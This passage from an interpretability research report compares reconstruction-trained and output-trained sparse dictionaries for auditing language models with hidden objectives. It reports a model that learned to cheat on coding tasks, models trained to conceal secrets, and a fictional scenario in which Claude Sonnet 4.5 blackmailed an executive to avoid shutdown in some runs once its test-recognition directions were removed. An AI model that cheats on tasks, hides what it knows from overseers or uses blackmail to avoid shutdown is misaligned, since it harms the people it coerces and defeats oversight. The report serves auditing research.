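The lens worked well on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. That model acted as though reward models, which score answers during training, preferred recipes with chocolate and advice to drink bottled water. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" among the lens's 25 strongest tokens at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was an ordinary multiplication problem. They found neither word when they applied the lens to a baseline model without the hidden objective, or when they applied the logit lens to the trained model. However, they already knew which words to count, while an auditor would have had to notice them among the other tokens.

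Another model in the study had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared when it began to answer ordinary coding requests. There was no signal on other kinds of prompt, so an auditor who tested only general conversation would have missed it.

The report's earlier example of direction A, which encodes whether a conversation is a test, has a rough counterpart in Claude. In one fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation", the share of runs in which Claude said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Claude still refused on ethical grounds in most runs. Here Claude's recognition of a test did affect its behaviour, so the training objective of an output-trained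 dictionary would favour keeping that information, provided that the training data included scenarios of this kind.

### Four kinds of hidden knowledge

Hidden knowledge can vary a lot in the activations or very little, and the network may or may not use it on the inputs used to train the dictionary. None of these audits separates all four combinations, so the table is reasoning from the two losses:

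| | Used on the dictionary's training inputs | Unused on those inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Large variance | Both dictionaries tend to keep it | Reconstruction training tends to keep it, output training to drop it |
| Small variance | Output training tends to keep it, reconstruction training may drop it | Both tend to drop it |

The choice of loss matters least when the information accounts for a lot of variance and the network uses it. For example, a model's replies might depend heavily on the user's profession, and the dictionary might be trained on conversations that often mention professions. The two dictionaries could still divide the information differently, and an auditor might recognise it more easily in one than in the other.

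The case for reconstruction training is strongest when an activation carries information that has large variance but no current use. Suppose a model tracks each user's employer but treats one employer differently. If that employer never appears in the dictionary's training data, employer information may have no effect on the model's output there, but it still varies a lot between users. A reconstruction-trained dictionary could therefore have employer features that an auditor would notice. The closest experimental support comes from the neutrino network, whose feature for bright, clean events survived output training only when the loss also had a reconstruction term.

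Output training works better when the secret resembles direction B, which has little variance but a large effect on the reply. For example, such a direction might determine whether a model recommends a safe or a dangerous dose. But this advantage depends on the dictionary's training text. If that text contains no questions about doses, the direction belongs in the bottom-right cell of the table.

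Rare triggers usually belong there too. Imagine that a dictionary has room for only one of two features, which are equally strong when active. One is common and slightly useful for predicting text. The other is active only when a trigger appears, but then it changes the output completely:

| Feature | How often it is active | Strength | KL divergence if dropped | Average reconstruction cost | Average output cost |
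|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 token in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Trigger | 1 token in 10 million | 10 | 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0000005 |

Dropping a feature raises the average reconstruction loss by its squared strength times how often it is active, and raises the average output loss by the KL divergence times the same frequency. Both losses favour keeping the common feature over the trigger's feature, by a factor of 10,000 for reconstruction and 200 for output. If the trigger never appears in the training data, dropping its feature raises neither loss.

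Training on output loss would require fewer added examples of the trigger than training on reconstruction loss. In this example, the trigger feature becomes worth keeping under output loss when it is active on more than one token in 50,000, compared with more than one in 1,000 under reconstruction loss. If the feature were weaker but had the same effect on the output, it would need to be even more common to be worth keeping under reconstruction loss.

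An auditor can add a trigger to the dictionary's training data only if they already know what it is. Having the model write users' messages might partly solve this problem, since the *AuditBench* auditor discovered the model's special treatment of Anthropic researchers this way. An auditor could train a dictionary on such messages and the model's replies. None of the audits tried this, and the training data would still lack any trigger that the model never writes.

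Some secrets have no variance, such as the gender model's user always being a woman, or always a man. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $c$ to every activation, a dictionary trained on that model can reproduce $c$ perfectly by adding it to the constant offset $b_d$. This satisfies both losses, but no feature represents the secret, so an auditor would not find it in the list of features. The real gender model probably represents the user's gender more strongly at some tokens than at others, so it is a less extreme case.

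A dictionary trained on the original model can avoid this problem, because gender varies across the dictionary's training text. The fine-tuned model's shift may then appear as an unusually active feature. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning could also reveal the shift. In an earlier version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues didn't mix unrelated conversations into the training data for the word-game and gender models. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the white-box methods unrealistically effective.

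### Does concealing a fact require consulting it?

There is an argument that output training should be enough to find a concealed fact. On this argument, a model has to use the secret to avoid revealing it, so the secret affects the reply, and a dictionary trained to preserve replies should keep it.

This works for some kinds of concealment. In the word game's training conversations, users guess words, and the model rejects wrong guesses and offers another hint. It can't do that reliably without using the secret word. But if someone demands the word, the model can refuse because of the topic, and it would give the same refusal whether the word was "gold" or "moon".

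Cywiński and colleagues give this as the reason their white-box tools often did poorly when the prompt asked directly for the secret word. When users asked for hints, an auditor with tokens from SAE features found the word 85% of the time, compared with 42% from the hints alone. When users demanded the word, those figures fell to 3% and 1%. The hints explain part of the drop, but the SAE tokens added 43 percentage points with hints and only 2 without.

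With the gender model, by contrast, the auditor with SAE descriptions identified the user's gender in 85% of ordinary exchanges and 87% of direct ones, so the information was usually present even when the model answered that it didn't know. The difference may arise because the researchers read the gender model's activations at the user's pronouns, such as "my", but read the word-game model's at the markers just before its reply. A model could represent the user's gender on reading "my" and then refuse to answer without using that information.

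Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can use its representation of a concept to avoid mentioning it. In one task, Claude needed a concept's J-space directions in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but not to name it. Telling Claude to ignore a concept also made the concept more likely to appear in the J-space than giving no instruction. However, these prompts named the concept to suppress, and a model trained to refuse a whole topic may behave differently.

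Changing the fact during a refusal would directly test whether the model uses it. In the gender model, a researcher could replace the features for a female user with those for a male one and see how the predictions change. If the model still produced the same refusal with almost the same probabilities, the refusal would depend on the topic. A large change would suggest that the model was using the user's gender, although the researcher would also need to try replacements of similar size for unrelated features. Neither secret-keeping study reports this test.

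The result would affect the choice of dictionary. If the model uses the fact when it refuses, output training on refusals should favour keeping the fact. If the fact is present but doesn't influence the refusal, reconstruction training is better placed to capture it. If the model refuses without representing the fact at all, neither dictionary can recover it from those activations. The auditor would do better to ask for something that requires the fact, such as a hint about the secret word or advice that depends on the user's gender.

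None of these audits compares reconstruction-trained and output-trained dictionaries on the same secret. The gender model would be a good place to start, because ordinary SAEs already find its secret and its advice depends on that secret. Researchers could train both kinds of dictionary on the original model with the same sparsity, once using conversations in which gender affects the reply and once using text in which it rarely does. If the reasoning here is right, the output-trained dictionary should lose more of its ability to reveal the secret than the reconstruction-trained one when both are trained on the second kind of text.
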